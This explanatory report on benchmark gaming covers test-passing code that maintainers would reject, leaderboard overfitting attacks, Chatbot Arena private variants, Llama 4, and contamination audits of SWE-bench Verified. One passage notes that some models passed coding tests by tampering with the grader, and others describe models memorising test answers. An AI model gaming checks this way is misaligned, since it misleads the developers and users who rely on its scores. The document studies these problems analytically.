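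A correction like this can remove too much. Some questions need a long answer, and a numbered list may be the clearest way to explain how to change a tyre. If better models also write longer replies, the formula can't fully separate quality from length. It can also remove too little, because it covers only features that someone thought to count. A developer could still win votes with a warmer tone or more flattery, and could learn which works best by entering several private variants on the Arena.

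### Passing the tests without writing good code

A programming benchmark usually runs a set of tests on the model's code, because software can do this cheaply and consistently. But a project's maintainers also care whether the code is readable, follows the project's conventions and leaves unrelated parts alone. Reinforcement learning that rewards only passing tests doesn't train a model to do these things.

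METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) measures how far the two standards differ. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, recruited four maintainers of three projects used in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers reviewed 296 code changes written by five AI models and decided whether they would accept each change, without knowing whether it came from AI or a person.

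Reviewers can be inconsistent or unusually strict, so METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted. They approved only 68% of these. METR treated that figure as the maximum, so a model with a 34% approval rate would get an adjusted score of 50%. Even after this adjustment, the models scored about 24 points lower with the maintainers than with the automatic tests, compared with 35 points before it. Roughly half of the changes that passed the tests would not have been accepted.

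Some of the rejected changes were only untidy. Others broke different parts of the program or failed to fix the original problem, even though they had passed the tests. The number of passing changes also didn't reflect differences in code quality between models. GPT-5 produced 61 passing changes and Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced 63, but METR judged GPT-5's code to be substantially worse than that of the Anthropic models.

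The gap does not prove that developers trained their models too narrowly on tests. The agents had one attempt and could not respond to a reviewer as a human programmer normally would, and METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and the maintainers covered only 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. But whatever the cause of the gap, the test score was clearly too optimistic for a company that plans to use an agent's code without much review.

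Reiter explains in *Do LLMs cheat on benchmarks* why the same tests work better inside a company. Programmers there want their tests to catch faults because they have to sell the product. A developer who wants a benchmark score only needs the tests to pass, and some models have passed them by tampering with the grader.

### A stricter standard for code

FrontierCode, a benchmark from the coding-agent company Cognition, measures whether a project's maintainer would accept a code change. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks that maintainers wrote for their own projects, spending more than 40 hours on each. A solution scores zero if it fails any requirement marked as a "blocker". The other requirements add points for qualities such as readability.

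Ordinary tests check whether the code works. Other checks limit which files the model may change and how much it may add. The benchmark also runs the tests the model wrote on the original, faulty code. They should fail there, because a test that passes before the repair has not detected the fault. A language model grades style against the maintainer's instructions.

One task asks for a single function that prints all of a program's warnings. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning but printed the remaining lines directly. The user would see the same text, so tests of the program's output would not have caught this. But if someone later changed the function to send warnings to a file, only the first line would go there, so the maintainer had made this a blocker.

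At launch in June 2026, Opus 4.8 had the best score on the 50 hardest tasks, at 13.4%, and scored 51.8% on the full set. Scores have since risen. According to Anthropic's launch announcement, Claude Fable 5.2 reached 49.1% in November on FrontierCode 2.0, which Artificial Analysis describes as 132 private tasks. The two versions contain different tasks.

This standard gives developers better things to train for. Writing a test that detects the original fault is useful in almost any project, and so is leaving unrelated files alone. The standard can still be narrower than real work. Maintainers disagree about style, as METR's 68% shows, and a developer could learn what the grading language model gives high scores to. Cognition also sells a coding agent, so it has a commercial interest in which qualities the benchmark rewards.

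### Planning more and moving less

The rule for ARC-AGI-3 shows how much a formula can tell a developer. With h for the human number of moves and a for the model's, the rule described earlier is

level score = (h/a)².

If a person needs 20 moves, a model that needs 25 scores 64%, one that needs 40 scores 25%, and one that needs 100 scores 4%. *ARC-AGI-3* explains that without squaring the ratio of human moves to model moves, a model that took twice as many moves as a person would get half the points, which its designers considered too generous.

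ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* counts only moves that affect the game, not reasoning, tool calls or internal retries. A model that cuts its moves from 40 to 25 by thinking for ten times as long therefore raises its score from 25% to 64%. A model can also write a program that simulates the game and try out plans in it without adding to its move count, which helps explain why the Schema harness suits this benchmark so well.

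The rule also affects when a model should experiment. Later levels carry more weight, so in a five-level game the first level is worth 1/15 of the score and the last is worth 5/15. A model that uses three times the human number of moves on one level while it works out the controls loses 8/9 of the credit for that level. This lowers the game score by about 6 points if it happens on the first level and 30 if it happens on the last. A developer could train the model to explore early and then play carefully.

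The maximum score for a level is 115%, according to both the text of *ARC-AGI-3* and the current documentation. The paper's equation, however, limits the ratio h/a to 1.15 before squaring it, which would allow 1.15², or about 132%. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the organisation raised the maximum score from 100% so that one poor level would not spoil an otherwise excellent game.

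The difference can affect a score even though no game can earn more than 100%. Suppose a model reaches the maximum on the first four levels of a five-level game. With a limit of 115%, it can use about 20% more moves than the human on the last level and still get 100% for the game. If the equation were correct, it could use about 68% more than the human.

*ARC-AGI-3* defends counting moves as a single measure of efficiency that also reflects data, time, computing power and risk. The count reflects data and risk fairly well, since a player who makes fewer moves sees less of the game and has fewer chances to make a serious mistake. It doesn't capture time or computing power, because a model can think for an hour before each move without losing points. ARC Prize's leaderboard shows the cost of each run separately. Whether thinking longer to make fewer moves suits a user depends on the job. Long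 planning makes sense for a robot handling fragile samples, where each movement is risky, but a customer waiting for a reply would rather be asked a few quick questions.

The comparison with people is also less even than the formula makes it appear. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $130 a session plus $5 for every game they solved, with no bonus for using few moves. To earn more in a 90-minute session, testers had reason to press a key and see what happened instead of planning. The baseline therefore comes from people who were trying to finish, while a developer who has read the formula can train a model to use as few moves as possible.

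## Leaderboard feedback and selective reporting

Each time the organisers of a hidden test return a score, they reveal a little about the answer key. A developer can fit the test set by submitting repeatedly and acting on the scores, a practice called adaptive overfitting.

Suppose a test has 4,000 yes-or-no questions, and contestants can read the questions but not the answers. A contestant submits a list of answers and gets 2,011 right. She then changes only her answer to the first question and gets 2,012 right, so the new answer is correct. By doing this for every question, she could recover the whole key in about 4,000 submissions without knowing anything about the subject.

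At that point she has the answers, and adaptive overfitting has become contamination. Milder forms never reveal individual answers. A team that tests two versions of a model and keeps the higher scorer doesn't know which items made the difference, but it has still used the hidden answers to choose.

### Scoring 60% by guessing

With 400 submissions, the contestant could learn 400 answers one at a time and guess the rest, for a score of about 55%. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe a better attack. In a slightly strengthened form, it works like this:

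1. Write 400 lists of 4,000 random answers.
2. Submit each list and note its score.
3. Reverse every answer in each list that scored below half. A list with 1,970 correct answers becomes one with 2,030.
4. For each question, choose the answer that most of the lists now give.

A random list typically gets about 2,000 answers right, give or take 32. After the third step, every list has at least 2,000 right, and the average is about 2,025, or 50.6%. The fourth step combines 400 of these slightly better lists. On a typical question, about 202.5 of the 400 lists have the right answer, give or take about 10, so the majority is right on about 60% of the questions.

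The same reasoning gives a general formula for *n* questions and *k* submissions:

- After the reversals, a list's average lead over 50% is about 0.4/√n.
- Across *k* lists, the correct answer therefore gets about 0.4k/√n votes more than half.
- Chance typically moves the number of votes by √k/2, so the lead is 0.8√(k/n) times the size of the chance variation.
- When this ratio is small, the normal curve turns it into an extra probability of about 0.4 times the ratio.

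The final score is therefore about

½ + 0.32√(k/n).

Quadrupling the number of submissions doubles the gain. A 200-question test is much easier to attack, since 20 submissions are enough to reach 60%.

Blum and Hardt discard the low-scoring lists instead of reversing them, which would give about 57% with the same numbers. They tested this on 12,000 random labels, only 4,000 of which counted towards the leaderboard. The attacker didn't need to know which ones. The leaderboard score rose with the number of submissions, while the score on the other 8,000 labels stayed close to 50%.

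Few contestants would submit random answers, but a team that tries hundreds of small changes to a real model and combines those that score well is doing something similar, perhaps without realising it.

### Returning less information

Organisers could round the scores, but with 4,000 items they would have to use increments larger than about 1.6 points to stop the attack. Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, rounded to a thousandth of a point.

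Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, releases a new score only if it beats the contestant's previous best by a set margin. Suppose the previous best is 81% and the margin is one point. If the next model scores 81.6%, the leaderboard still shows 81%, but if it scores 82.3%, the leaderboard shows the rounded score, 82%.

Most random lists don't beat the previous best by the required margin, so the attacker learns only that they failed. With a one-point margin, the displayed score can change at most about 100 times, however many lists the attacker submits. Blum and Hardt prove that the leaderboard's error is at most on the order of (log(k)/n)<sup>1/3</sup>. Going from 400 to 40,000 submissions multiplies √(k/n) by ten but raises this bound by only about a fifth.

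The Ladder also has a version that sets its own margin, using a statistical test of whether the new model is better. Applying this version to 1,785 submissions from a past Kaggle competition barely changed the ranking. That competition had shown little overfitting, so the result mainly shows that the Ladder does little harm when entrants aren't gaming the leaderboard.

The Ladder gives honest contestants no credit for a real improvement smaller than the margin. It also works less well if one team can open many accounts. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of test items needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

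*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) proposes a reusable holdout for researchers who have training data of the same kind as the hidden data. The procedure, Thresholdout, calculates a model's accuracy on both. If the two figures differ by less than a threshold, such as one percentage point with a small random adjustment, the researcher gets the training accuracy, which she could have calculated herself. If they differ by more, she gets the hidden accuracy with random noise added. Thresholdout stops answering after it has given a fixed number of these noisy answers.

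A researcher whose model scores 90% on the training data and 89.6% on the hidden data will usually see 90%. She learns that the model has not overfitted, but almost nothing about the hidden items. If the hidden accuracy is 84%, she sees a figure near 84% and knows that the model has overfitted. Dwork and colleagues prove that the number of such checks the hidden data can support grows exponentially with its size, provided that few of them reveal overfitting. The proof relies on differential privacy, a way of ensuring that no answer depends much on any single record.

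Neither remedy suits most language-model benchmarks. Many have no training set from the same source, so Thresholdout would have nothing to compare the hidden score with. And when the answer key is public, a developer can calculate as many exact scores as it likes on its own computers.

### Baidu's 30 accounts

A simpler protection is to limit how often each team can submit. The organisers of the ImageNet image-recognition competition allowed two submissions a week. In June 2015, they announced that a team from the Chinese company Baidu had used at least 30 accounts to submit at least 200 times in under six months, when the limit would have allowed about 48 submissions (ImageNet, 2015). Over five days in March, the team had submitted more than 40 times.

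The organisers explained that this could let a team test many nearly identical systems and report the best, which they called "a small but potentially significant advantage". The team could also use the test results to decide what to work on next. Small advantages mattered because the leading teams were very close. The BBC's *Chinese search giant Baidu disqualified from AI test* gives error rates of 4.8% and 4.94% for the two nearest rivals, Google and Microsoft.

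The organisers said that Baidu's results were not directly comparable with other teams' and asked the company not to submit again for 12 months. The team's leader, Ren Wu, signed an apology for exceeding the limit. AIwire (2015) reported that Baidu later dismissed him and that he denied breaking any rules.

### Picking the best of several scores

A team can gain the first advantage that ImageNet's organisers described without learning anything from the scores. If a developer tests ten equally good versions of a model, some will score higher than others by luck. Each version is measured fairly, but the highest score is likely to be too high.

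This effect depends on the standard error, the typical size of the chance error in a score. If the errors are independent and roughly follow the normal curve, the best of ten equally good variants will on average score 1.54 standard errors above their true level. The table applies this to a 500-item test on which every variant's true score is 70%, so the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3/500), or about 2 percentage points.

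| Equal variants tested | Expected excess of the best (standard errors) | Excess on the 500-item test (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.2 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 3.8 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 4.6 |

The first few variants add the most, so a limit of ten variants would still allow about two-thirds of the excess from 50. These figures are close to the maximum for equally good variants. Versions of the same model tend to fail on the same items, so chance often raises or lowers their scores together, and picking the best one gains less.

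Baidu's potential gain from luck was much smaller in points because ImageNet's test set had 100,000 images. At an error rate near 5%, the standard error is about 0.07 of a point. The best of 200 equally good systems would beat their average by about 0.2 points if their errors were independent, and by less if the systems were nearly identical. But even 0.1 of a point was close to the difference between Google's and Microsoft's error rates.

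Variants usually differ in quality as well as luck. If their true scores have variance σ<sub>t</sub>² and chance adds variance σ<sub>c</sub>², then on average a share

σ<sub>t</sub>² / (σ<sub>t</sub>² + σ<sub>c</sub>²)

of the winner's lead over the average variant is real, and the rest is luck. A new test of the winner would remove the luck and leave the real part.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

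A 2025 dispute over Chatbot Arena was largely about how much of such a lead was real. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) reported that the Arena let some companies test many anonymous variants of a model and publish a score only for the one they chose. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which enters its models on the leaderboard.

For the paper "The Leaderboard Illusion", researchers collected 5,864 of Chatbot Arena's head-to-head comparisons, called battles, between January and March 2025, and asked the anonymous models who had made them. They identified ten private variants from Google and 27 from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4. They found another 16 from Meta on the Arena's separate leaderboard for images. They found none from academic laboratories. The counts are approximate because a model can be wrong about who made it, and some of the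 Arena's own test systems replied that OpenAI had trained them.

Singh and colleagues then simulated how much a company could gain by publishing only its best variant. A summary in the paper gives a gain of about 100 rating points from 10 variants, but a revised description of the same simulation gives about 50 points from 20. On the Arena's scale, a model with a 100-point lead over another should win about 64% of their battles, and one with a 50-point lead about 57%.

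The lower figure is consistent with the paper's formula if the variants' true ratings are assumed to have a standard deviation of 20 points. Arena objected in its reply that the researchers had chosen this spread arbitrarily and that it determined the result. The company's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, added that the simulation combined real differences between variants with luck. It argued that fresh votes remove the luck and that helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's purpose.

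The Arena is mostly right about how much luck contributes to the winner's lead. A rating based on 3,000 votes has a standard error of about 6 points. If the variants' true ratings vary by 20 points, about nine-tenths of the winner's lead reflects a real difference in how much voters like them. For 50 identical variants, where any lead is luck, the Arena estimated a gain of 11 points and Singh and colleagues estimated 18. Singh and colleagues used an approximate formula that overstates the effect, and the exact calculation gives about 14.

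But the Arena's defence holds only if the variant its voters like best is also the best for other people. When a company tests 27 variants and publishes one, it may be choosing the one that best suits the Arena's visitors and their questions, which would be benchmark-specific optimisation. Collecting more votes will not reveal this, because new voters on the same site are likely to have similar tastes.

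Singh and colleagues also tested the effect on the real leaderboard by entering two identical copies of a small Cohere model, Aya-Vision-8B, under different names. The copies received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. A company that published only the higher rating would have gained four places by luck. The Arena pointed out that the margins of error overlapped, as expected from identical models, but this doesn't refute the researchers' point.

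They then entered two different versions of a larger model, both of which had done well in Cohere's internal tests. The two scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models ranked between them. The 38-point gap is about twice the typical chance difference for that number of votes, so it probably reflects some real difference in voters' preferences. Without the Arena, Cohere might easily have released the less popular version.

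### Who gets the users' questions

A company that tests a model on the Arena from its own servers also receives every question that visitors ask the model. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all the Arena's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models whose parameters anyone can download had received a combined 29.7%.

A company's share rises when it tests private variants and when the Arena chooses its models for battles more often. On their busiest days, single models from Google and OpenAI took part in about 34% of the battles in the researchers' sample, compared with 3.3% for a model from the smaller company Reka. The Arena says that it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience, and that any company can submit as many variants as its systems can handle.

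Old questions help a developer prepare for new ones because some questions are asked again. Of the questions that Cohere's models received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January.

To estimate how much Arena data helps, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on three mixtures containing 0%, 30% and 70% Arena data. They tested the three versions on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from Arena users, with GPT-4o as the judge. The win rate against Llama-3.1-8B rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 42.7% with 30% and 49.9% with 70%. On MMLU, the three versions scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%, respectively.

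The Arena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed set of questions with a machine judge, so the result doesn't show how many points the data would add on the live leaderboard. That is fair, although Singh and colleagues report that ArenaHard's rankings closely match the Arena's. The MMLU result is also weaker evidence than it seems for their conclusion that the gains do not generalise, because training a model to answer visitors' questions was unlikely to add much to its factual knowledge. A better check would have been to ask people who had never used the Arena which version they preferred.

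Singh and colleagues also criticized how the Arena retires models. They found that 205 of its 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in battles, although the Arena listed only 47 as retired. A retired model keeps a rating based on the questions visitors asked while it was active, so a model that is good at programming can't benefit if visitors later ask more programming questions. In a simulation with four models, the order of all four changed when one was removed before the mix of questions shifted.

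### Llama 4

Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025. Its announcement, which Willison reproduced, advertised that an "experimental chat version" of the Maverick model had scored 1417 on the Arena. The conference abstract of *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports that one provider, which it doesn't name, tested 27 private variants before publishing a model that ranked second.

The downloadable version was a different model. After users complained, the Arena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) describes the experimental version's replies as longer and more heavily formatted than usual, with frequent emoticons. The downloadable version came 32nd when the Arena tested it, according to a user's post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

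Luck cannot explain such a large fall. With 27 equally good variants and 3,000 votes each, luck would raise the best score by only about 13 points, and the two identical Cohere models were only 17 points and four places apart. Meta had advertised a model that voters liked much more than the one it released.

It is less clear whether Meta broke a rule. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the Arena did not specifically forbid customised models and that Meta had put "Experimental" in the model's name. However, the leaderboard did not show that the score was for a different model from the downloadable one. In a statement that Willison (2025) quoted, the Arena said Meta should have made clear that it had customised the model "to optimize for human preference", and promised to update its own policies.

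In its reply to Singh and colleagues, the Arena said it would also mark retired models and state explicitly that every company may test several variants before release. If a company had tested more than ten variants in parallel, the published score would be "provisional" until the released model had received 2,000 fresh votes. The Arena did not accept the researchers' main recommendation to publish every variant's score and not let companies withdraw any.

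The provisional label only partly addresses luck. A company that tests exactly ten equally good variants with 2,000 votes each can expect to gain about 12 points without triggering the rule. If the final rating gives the old votes the same weight as 2,000 new ones, about half of any lead gained by luck will remain when the label is removed. The label also doesn't stop a company from choosing the variant that best suits the Arena's voters.

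### Why many reused tests have held up

Blum and Hardt's attack shows what is possible, but studies of older benchmarks have found surprisingly little adaptive overfitting.

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a smaller image benchmark. Researchers had used both benchmarks intensively for about ten years. The new test sets closely followed the original procedures. For ImageNet, the team took 10,000 pictures from the same website and a similar period, and hired workers on the same online marketplace to check the labels. Every model scored lower on the new images, by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10.

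A drop in accuracy from an old test to a new one can have three parts: adaptive overfitting to the old test, a difference between the kinds of images in the two tests, and luck in which images the new test contains. With 10,000 images, luck could account for only about one percentage point.

To separate the other two, Recht and colleagues compared models from different years. If researchers had been fitting the old test, later models should have gained less on the new one. Instead, the scores on ImageNet followed this line:

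new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2%.

A model that scored 70% on the old test would score about 57.5% on the new one, and a model that scored 80% would score about 68.6%. A 10-point gain on the old images thus corresponded to a gain of about 11 points on the new ones. The models' ranking hardly changed. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder, and they could almost exactly reproduce the old scores by choosing the easiest images from their collection. A drop in scores on a rebuilt test is therefore not enough to show overfitting.

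*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) examined 120 Kaggle competitions. Kaggle splits each test set in two. Contestants see their scores on one part during the competition, and their scores on the other part decide the winner. A large gap between the two scores would suggest that contestants had overfitted to the first part.

In most competitions scored by accuracy, the two scores were very close, and any overfitting among the best entries was typically less than one point. The most popular of these competitions received 35,247 submissions on about 249,000 test items. An attacker with that many submissions could have gained about 12 points on yes-or-no items, but the actual scores on the two parts almost matched.

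The best entries showed larger gaps than a random split would usually produce, so some overfitting may have occurred. Three of the 34 accuracy competitions also had more serious problems. In one, the two parts of the test set were not comparable. Another had 4,000 test items from only seven people, and the third had only 90 items in its public part.

Blum and Hardt suggest that overfitting is often small because contestants may follow the Ladder's rule voluntarily, using the test only to check whether a new model clearly beats their previous best. The contestants' models may also be too alike to reveal much about the hidden answers. Roelofs and colleagues think many contestants used the same software libraries, and when two models agree on nearly every item, any difference in their scores comes from the few where they disagree. Kaggle's contestants also had a reason not to overfit, since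 the visible scores did not decide who won.

These explanations apply only partly to language models. Many of the tests are small. Terminal-Bench 2.0, for example, is about the same size as the Kaggle test with 90 public items. Developers can also run many tests privately, with no submission limit, and there is often no second hidden set to correct the ranking later.

However, developers have had much larger gains to pursue than chance can provide. GPT-6 Astra's 55-point lead over GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3, for example, is too large to have come from picking the luckiest of a few runs. Luck matters more when two models score within a few points of each other on a test with a few hundred items.

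The older studies also tested only for overfitting to particular test items. A gain from training on data that resembles the test would carry over to a rebuilt test with the same format, so it would look like real progress under Recht and colleagues' method, even if the model did no better at other tasks.

### Choosing which benchmarks to publish

A company can also choose which benchmark results to publish after testing its model. Suppose two equally good models are tested on 20 benchmarks, and chance alone decides which scores higher on each. Each model will lead on about ten. Either company could make its model look consistently better by publishing only the results where it leads, even though every published score would be accurate.

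Companies have a lot of freedom in choosing which benchmarks to report. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, found that 11 major developers highlighted 231 benchmarks across 139 model releases in 2025. Of these benchmarks, 63.2% appeared in only one developer's releases, and 38.5% appeared in only one release. A few, such as GPQA-Diamond and AIME 2025, were widely used.

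Baack and colleagues argue that companies use benchmarks more as "flexible narrative devices" for positioning their products than as standard measurements. They found that different companies described the same benchmark as evidence of different abilities, depending on what each wanted to emphasise about its model.

Some of this variety has ordinary causes. A company selling a coding agent has good reason to report programming tests that a company selling a medical model would leave out, and developers drop tests once every model scores near 100%. The dataset contains only the benchmarks that companies chose to highlight, so it can't show how often they ran a test but didn't report the result because they disliked it.

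## How much of a score comes from knowing the test

A model sometimes scores higher on a public benchmark than on new questions of the same kind because its developer prepared it for the benchmark. People often infer preparation from such a gap, but the gap can have other causes, and it doesn't include any gains from preparation that raise both scores.

### What the gap measures

Suppose a model takes a public test and then a fresh one, with new items that its developer has never seen. As a simplification, each score can be written as a sum of percentage points:

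public score = a + s + p + d<sub>1</sub>

fresh score = a + s + d<sub>2</sub>

- a is what the model would score through ability alone.
- s is what preparation for the benchmark adds on both tests.
- p is what preparation adds on the public test only.
- d<sub>1</sub> and d<sub>2</sub> are the effects of everything else, such as difficulty, settings and luck.

Subtracting one from the other gives

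gap = p + (d<sub>1</sub> − d<sub>2</sub>).

The gap between the two scores leaves out s, the benefit shared by both tests. If a model's ability is worth 60 points, and preparation adds 15 points on each test and another 2 on the public one, then, all else being equal, the model scores 77% on the public test and 75% on the other. The gap is 2 points, although preparation added 17 points to the public score.

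To treat the gap as a measure of benchmark-specific optimisation, an evaluator needs four premises:

1. The two sets of items are equally difficult for the model.
2. They test the same ability.
3. The evaluator ran both with the same harness and settings.
4. No answers from either set reached the model.

Equal difficulty is hard to establish, because questions that people find equally easy may not be equally easy for a model. *CleanScore* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) cites an analysis by Xiao and Cheng of HellaSwag, a common-sense test. Base models with no known exposure to the test scored about 21 points higher on the original items than on paraphrases, so rewording alone had made it much harder. The rebuilt ImageNet test was also harder than the original.

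Two test sets can also differ in the ability they test. SWE-Bench Pro takes its programming tasks from both public and private code repositories. A company's private code may depend on in-house tools that have no public documentation, so a model could do worse on tasks from that code even if its developer knew nothing about the benchmark. The lower score would still be more useful to a company with a lot of private code.

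Different test settings alone can produce a large gap between a model's scores on original and rewritten problems. When Opoku and Banahene limited replies to 320 tokens, Qwen2.5-7B scored 71.0% on a sample of 200 GSM8K problems. With 768 tokens and a program that also accepted boxed answers, it scored 93.0%. The same change raised its score on rewritten problems from 71.5% to 93.8%, so the gap stayed close to zero. If the developer had published the 93.0% and an outsider had tested the rewritten problems with the first settings, the model would have appeared to lose more than 21 points because of unfamiliar wording.

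If the public answers leaked, a gap between public and private scores may be due to contamination rather than optimisation. If the private answers leaked as well, the gap may disappear.

Chance also affects the gap between two scores. If a model's true score is 70% on two separate sets of 200 items, its measured scores will often differ by several points, and about one time in twenty by more than 9. Using rewritten versions of the same items as the second set reduces this noise, because a problem that is hard in one wording is usually hard in another. However, rewritten items are also closer to the originals, so more of the benefit of preparation carries over to them and the gap reflects less of it.

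### Fresh arithmetic problems

Two 2024 studies made this kind of comparison well known. GSM1k is a set of new school arithmetic problems written to match GSM8K in style and difficulty. Some model families scored up to 8% lower on it than on GSM8K, and others scored about the same on both. GSM-Symbolic, from researchers at Apple, turned GSM8K problems into templates and varied the names and numbers. Models generally did worse when the numbers changed.

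As with the ARC puzzles, training on lookalike data can raise scores on both sets. A small gap between the two scores on tests like these is therefore evidence against the model having memorised answers, but it is little help in telling whether the developer used such data.

Opoku and Banahene made an even closer comparison. They took 200 items each from GSM8K and ARC Challenge and had a language model write two new versions of each. The new GSM8K problems kept the numbers, the logic and the answer but changed the names and sentences. The new ARC Challenge items changed the question but kept the same four options.

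The researchers compared five open models' scores on the original and rewritten items. To estimate how much rewriting normally affects a score, they also created 100 new problems and rewrote those in the same way. The models could not have seen any version of these problems before.

Across the ten combinations of model and benchmark, the difference ranged from 2.5 points higher on the rewritten items to 4.5 points higher on the originals. None of these differences was statistically significant. Allowing more time to answer and scoring ARC Challenge differently did not change this conclusion.

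The audit would have missed some fairly large effects. Opoku and Banahene simulated a ten-point advantage on the original wording, and the ordinary test for a gap detected it at least 95% of the time. But their full rule, which also required ruling out an effect of the rewriting itself, detected it in only 5% of the GSM8K audits and 11% of the ARC Challenge audits, partly because there were few entirely new problems.

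### Deliberately leaking the test

Opoku and Banahene then tested whether this kind of audit could detect known contamination. They fine-tuned four small models on 100 of the audited GSM8K items, mixed with 900 other training examples, and held out the other 100 audited items. Fine-tuning can change a model's general ability, so they measured how much more the scores changed on the leaked items than on the held-out items. The table gives averages over four training runs, in percentage points.

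| Model | Gain on the leaked wording | Gain on unseen rewrites | Gap an auditor would see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 24.3 | 15.4 | 8.9 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 12.5 | 4.0 | 8.5 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 46.0 | 36.1 | 9.9 |
| StableLM-2-1.6B | 18.0 | 21.3 | −3.3 |
| Average | 25.2 | 19.2 | 6.0 |

About three-quarters of the average gain carried over to rewritten items that the models had never seen, so an auditor comparing scores on the two wordings would see only the remaining 6 points. For StableLM, the gap was reversed. The three-quarters estimate is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 50% to 113%, and it comes from small models and a concentrated leak. OLMo's figures are also unusual because, in one run, fine-tuning lowered its score on the items left out of training by 34 points. Much of its measured gain therefore came from avoiding that loss on the leaked items.

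The result was more extreme on ARC Challenge. Training StableLM on questions followed by the text of the correct option added 49 points on the original items and 51 on the rewritten ones. The rewritten items kept the original options, so the model could recognise the correct one in both versions. When the researchers also reworded the options, the gain was still 24 points.

An earlier attempt at the same experiment lowered the model's score on the leaked items by 18 points. The training examples gave the answer as a letter, but the harness compared the probabilities of the options' full texts and never showed the model any letters. The training made the model favour whichever option came first. Even leaked answers may not help a model that learns them in a form the harness doesn't use.

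### A gap of zero after legitimate practice

Opoku and Banahene report that Xiao and Cheng examined 74 versions of Llama-2-7B that researchers had fine-tuned in known ways. Xiao and Cheng calculated how much better each version did on original benchmark items than on paraphrases, and compared this gap with that of a clean base model. The gap was 18.7 points larger when the test set had been leaked, and 1.2 points smaller for models trained only on the benchmark's official training set.

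The audit can therefore distinguish leaked test items from permitted practice, which is useful for catching contamination. But this also means a gap of zero doesn't show that a developer did nothing special for the test. Practice on the official training problems may help as much with a paraphrase as with the original, in which case the whole benefit is part of s. The −1.2 points don't measure that benefit, but the equal fine-tuning experiments discussed earlier suggest it can be large.

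Preparation can also leave a gap without any memorised answers. In another experiment, Opoku and Banahene trained two very small models on half of a set of 120 arithmetic problems. In one model, this training raised the advantage of the original wording by 2 points more than practice on unrelated arithmetic problems did. The advantage was no larger on the problems the model had trained on than on the others, so the researchers think the model had learned the style of the whole set. The second model showed a similar pattern, but its results varied too much between runs to be conclusive.

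In *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education*, Song, Yan and colleagues (2026) tried to detect contamination without writing new items. They used 100 multiple-choice questions. In the clean condition, one copy of a model passed each question on as fully as it could, and a second copy answered from that message alone. In the noisy condition, one or more copies removed some of the information, reworded the rest and added irrelevant details before passing it on. Several models sometimes scored higher in the noisy condition. Song and colleagues suggest that the combined fragments had triggered memories of the test.

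Memory may explain the result, but the clean condition used only one messenger, while the noisy condition used up to several. Seeing several versions of a question may help a model because one version brings out a detail that another obscures. Comparing equal numbers of clean and noisy messages would better test whether memory was responsible.

### Why OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified

A public score can also mislead if the test is faulty. In the six months before February 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. To find out why models were still failing, OpenAI selected the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in about 82 of the tasks (59.4%).

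In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the hidden tests required details of the original solution that the task description didn't mention. One task was to make a diagram tool read the type labels in Python code. The tests tried to load a function called `get_annotation`, so they failed any solution that used another name, even if it worked. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that nobody had asked for. One description covered a single fault in a mathematics function, but the original fix had repaired three and the tests checked all three. Another 5.1% had other problems.

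The 82 faulty tasks make up about 16% of the benchmark. A model that solved all the other tasks and none of these would score 83.6%, only about 3 points above the best score at the time. The actual maximum could be higher, because a model could guess the right function name, or lower, because the unaudited tasks may have faults too. Scores could therefore have risen more slowly because few fair tasks were left to solve, even if models were still improving quickly.

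Faults like these also make remembering the original solution more valuable. A capable programmer has no reason to choose the name `get_annotation`, but a model that has seen the fix may use it. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, which account for 6.2 points on the full benchmark. In one of these tasks, the tests required a setting called `edit_only`, which the description didn't clearly ask for. The model's reasoning included a note that the setting had probably appeared in version 4.1 or 4.2 of the software. The model may have learned this from public release notes, without seeing the benchmark item.

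To find more direct evidence of memorisation, OpenAI gave GPT-5 the task descriptions, fixes and tests, and had it question three other models over 15 turns. Another model checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much. With a short hint, GPT-5.2 reproduced one fix exactly. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from another fix word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash reproduced a task description and its fix from the task's ID number alone.

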